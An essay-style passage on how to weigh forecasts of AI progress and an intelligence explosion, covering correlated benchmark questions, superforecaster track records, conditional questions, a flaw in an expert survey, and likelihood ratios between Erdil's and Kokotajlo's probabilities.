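These scores come from fewer independent tests than there are questions. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist make opposite forecasts on ten questions. If the questions are unrelated, the optimist has about a one in a thousand chance of winning all ten by luck. If all ten depend entirely on whether AI keeps improving at its new pace, the chance is one in two. AI scores in mathematics, programming and computer use fall between these two cases, because they aren't perfectly linked but depend on the same models and spending.

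People who expected AI to keep getting better at research tasks have been right, so their dates for an automated coder or researcher deserve more weight. Their record is weaker evidence about whether automated research would then keep accelerating. That depends on the returns to research and on bottlenecks, and a forecaster could have predicted every benchmark score by extending a trend, without a view on either. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, could agree on next year's scores and still disagree about an intelligence explosion.

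The superforecasters gave explosive growth this century a 2.5% chance in the same tournament where they underestimated AI most, which is a reason to put less weight on that forecast. But they matched the experts across all 38 questions, and their usual method of starting from how often similar events have happened works well for most forecasts. It works badly for rapid changes with few precedents, and the two sides disagree about whether such a change is coming.

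Conditional questions, such as whether AI progress would speed up further if AI took over all the coding, might test the disagreement more directly. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that nobody knows how far this success extends to conditional ones. It is also unclear whether people who forecast well on traditional questions do so on conditional ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the Institute's panel has also begun to ask about AI speeding up AI research. Some relevant forecasts may therefore eventually be scored.

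The Institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the panelists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. A panelist certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the others to call it rapid.

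Clark has made his forecast easier to judge by saying in advance what a miss would mean. If no AI can train its own successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

Even the explosion itself, or its absence by 2029, would be only limited evidence for one forecast over the other. If Erdil's probability is 20% and Kokotajlo's is 50%, an explosion before 2029 would be 2.5 times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's, and no explosion would be 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's view as on Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's real figure is somewhat higher, which would raise both ratios a little. But his forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows the AI companies down, so if governments or the companies themselves do, the result may not be evidence for either forecast.
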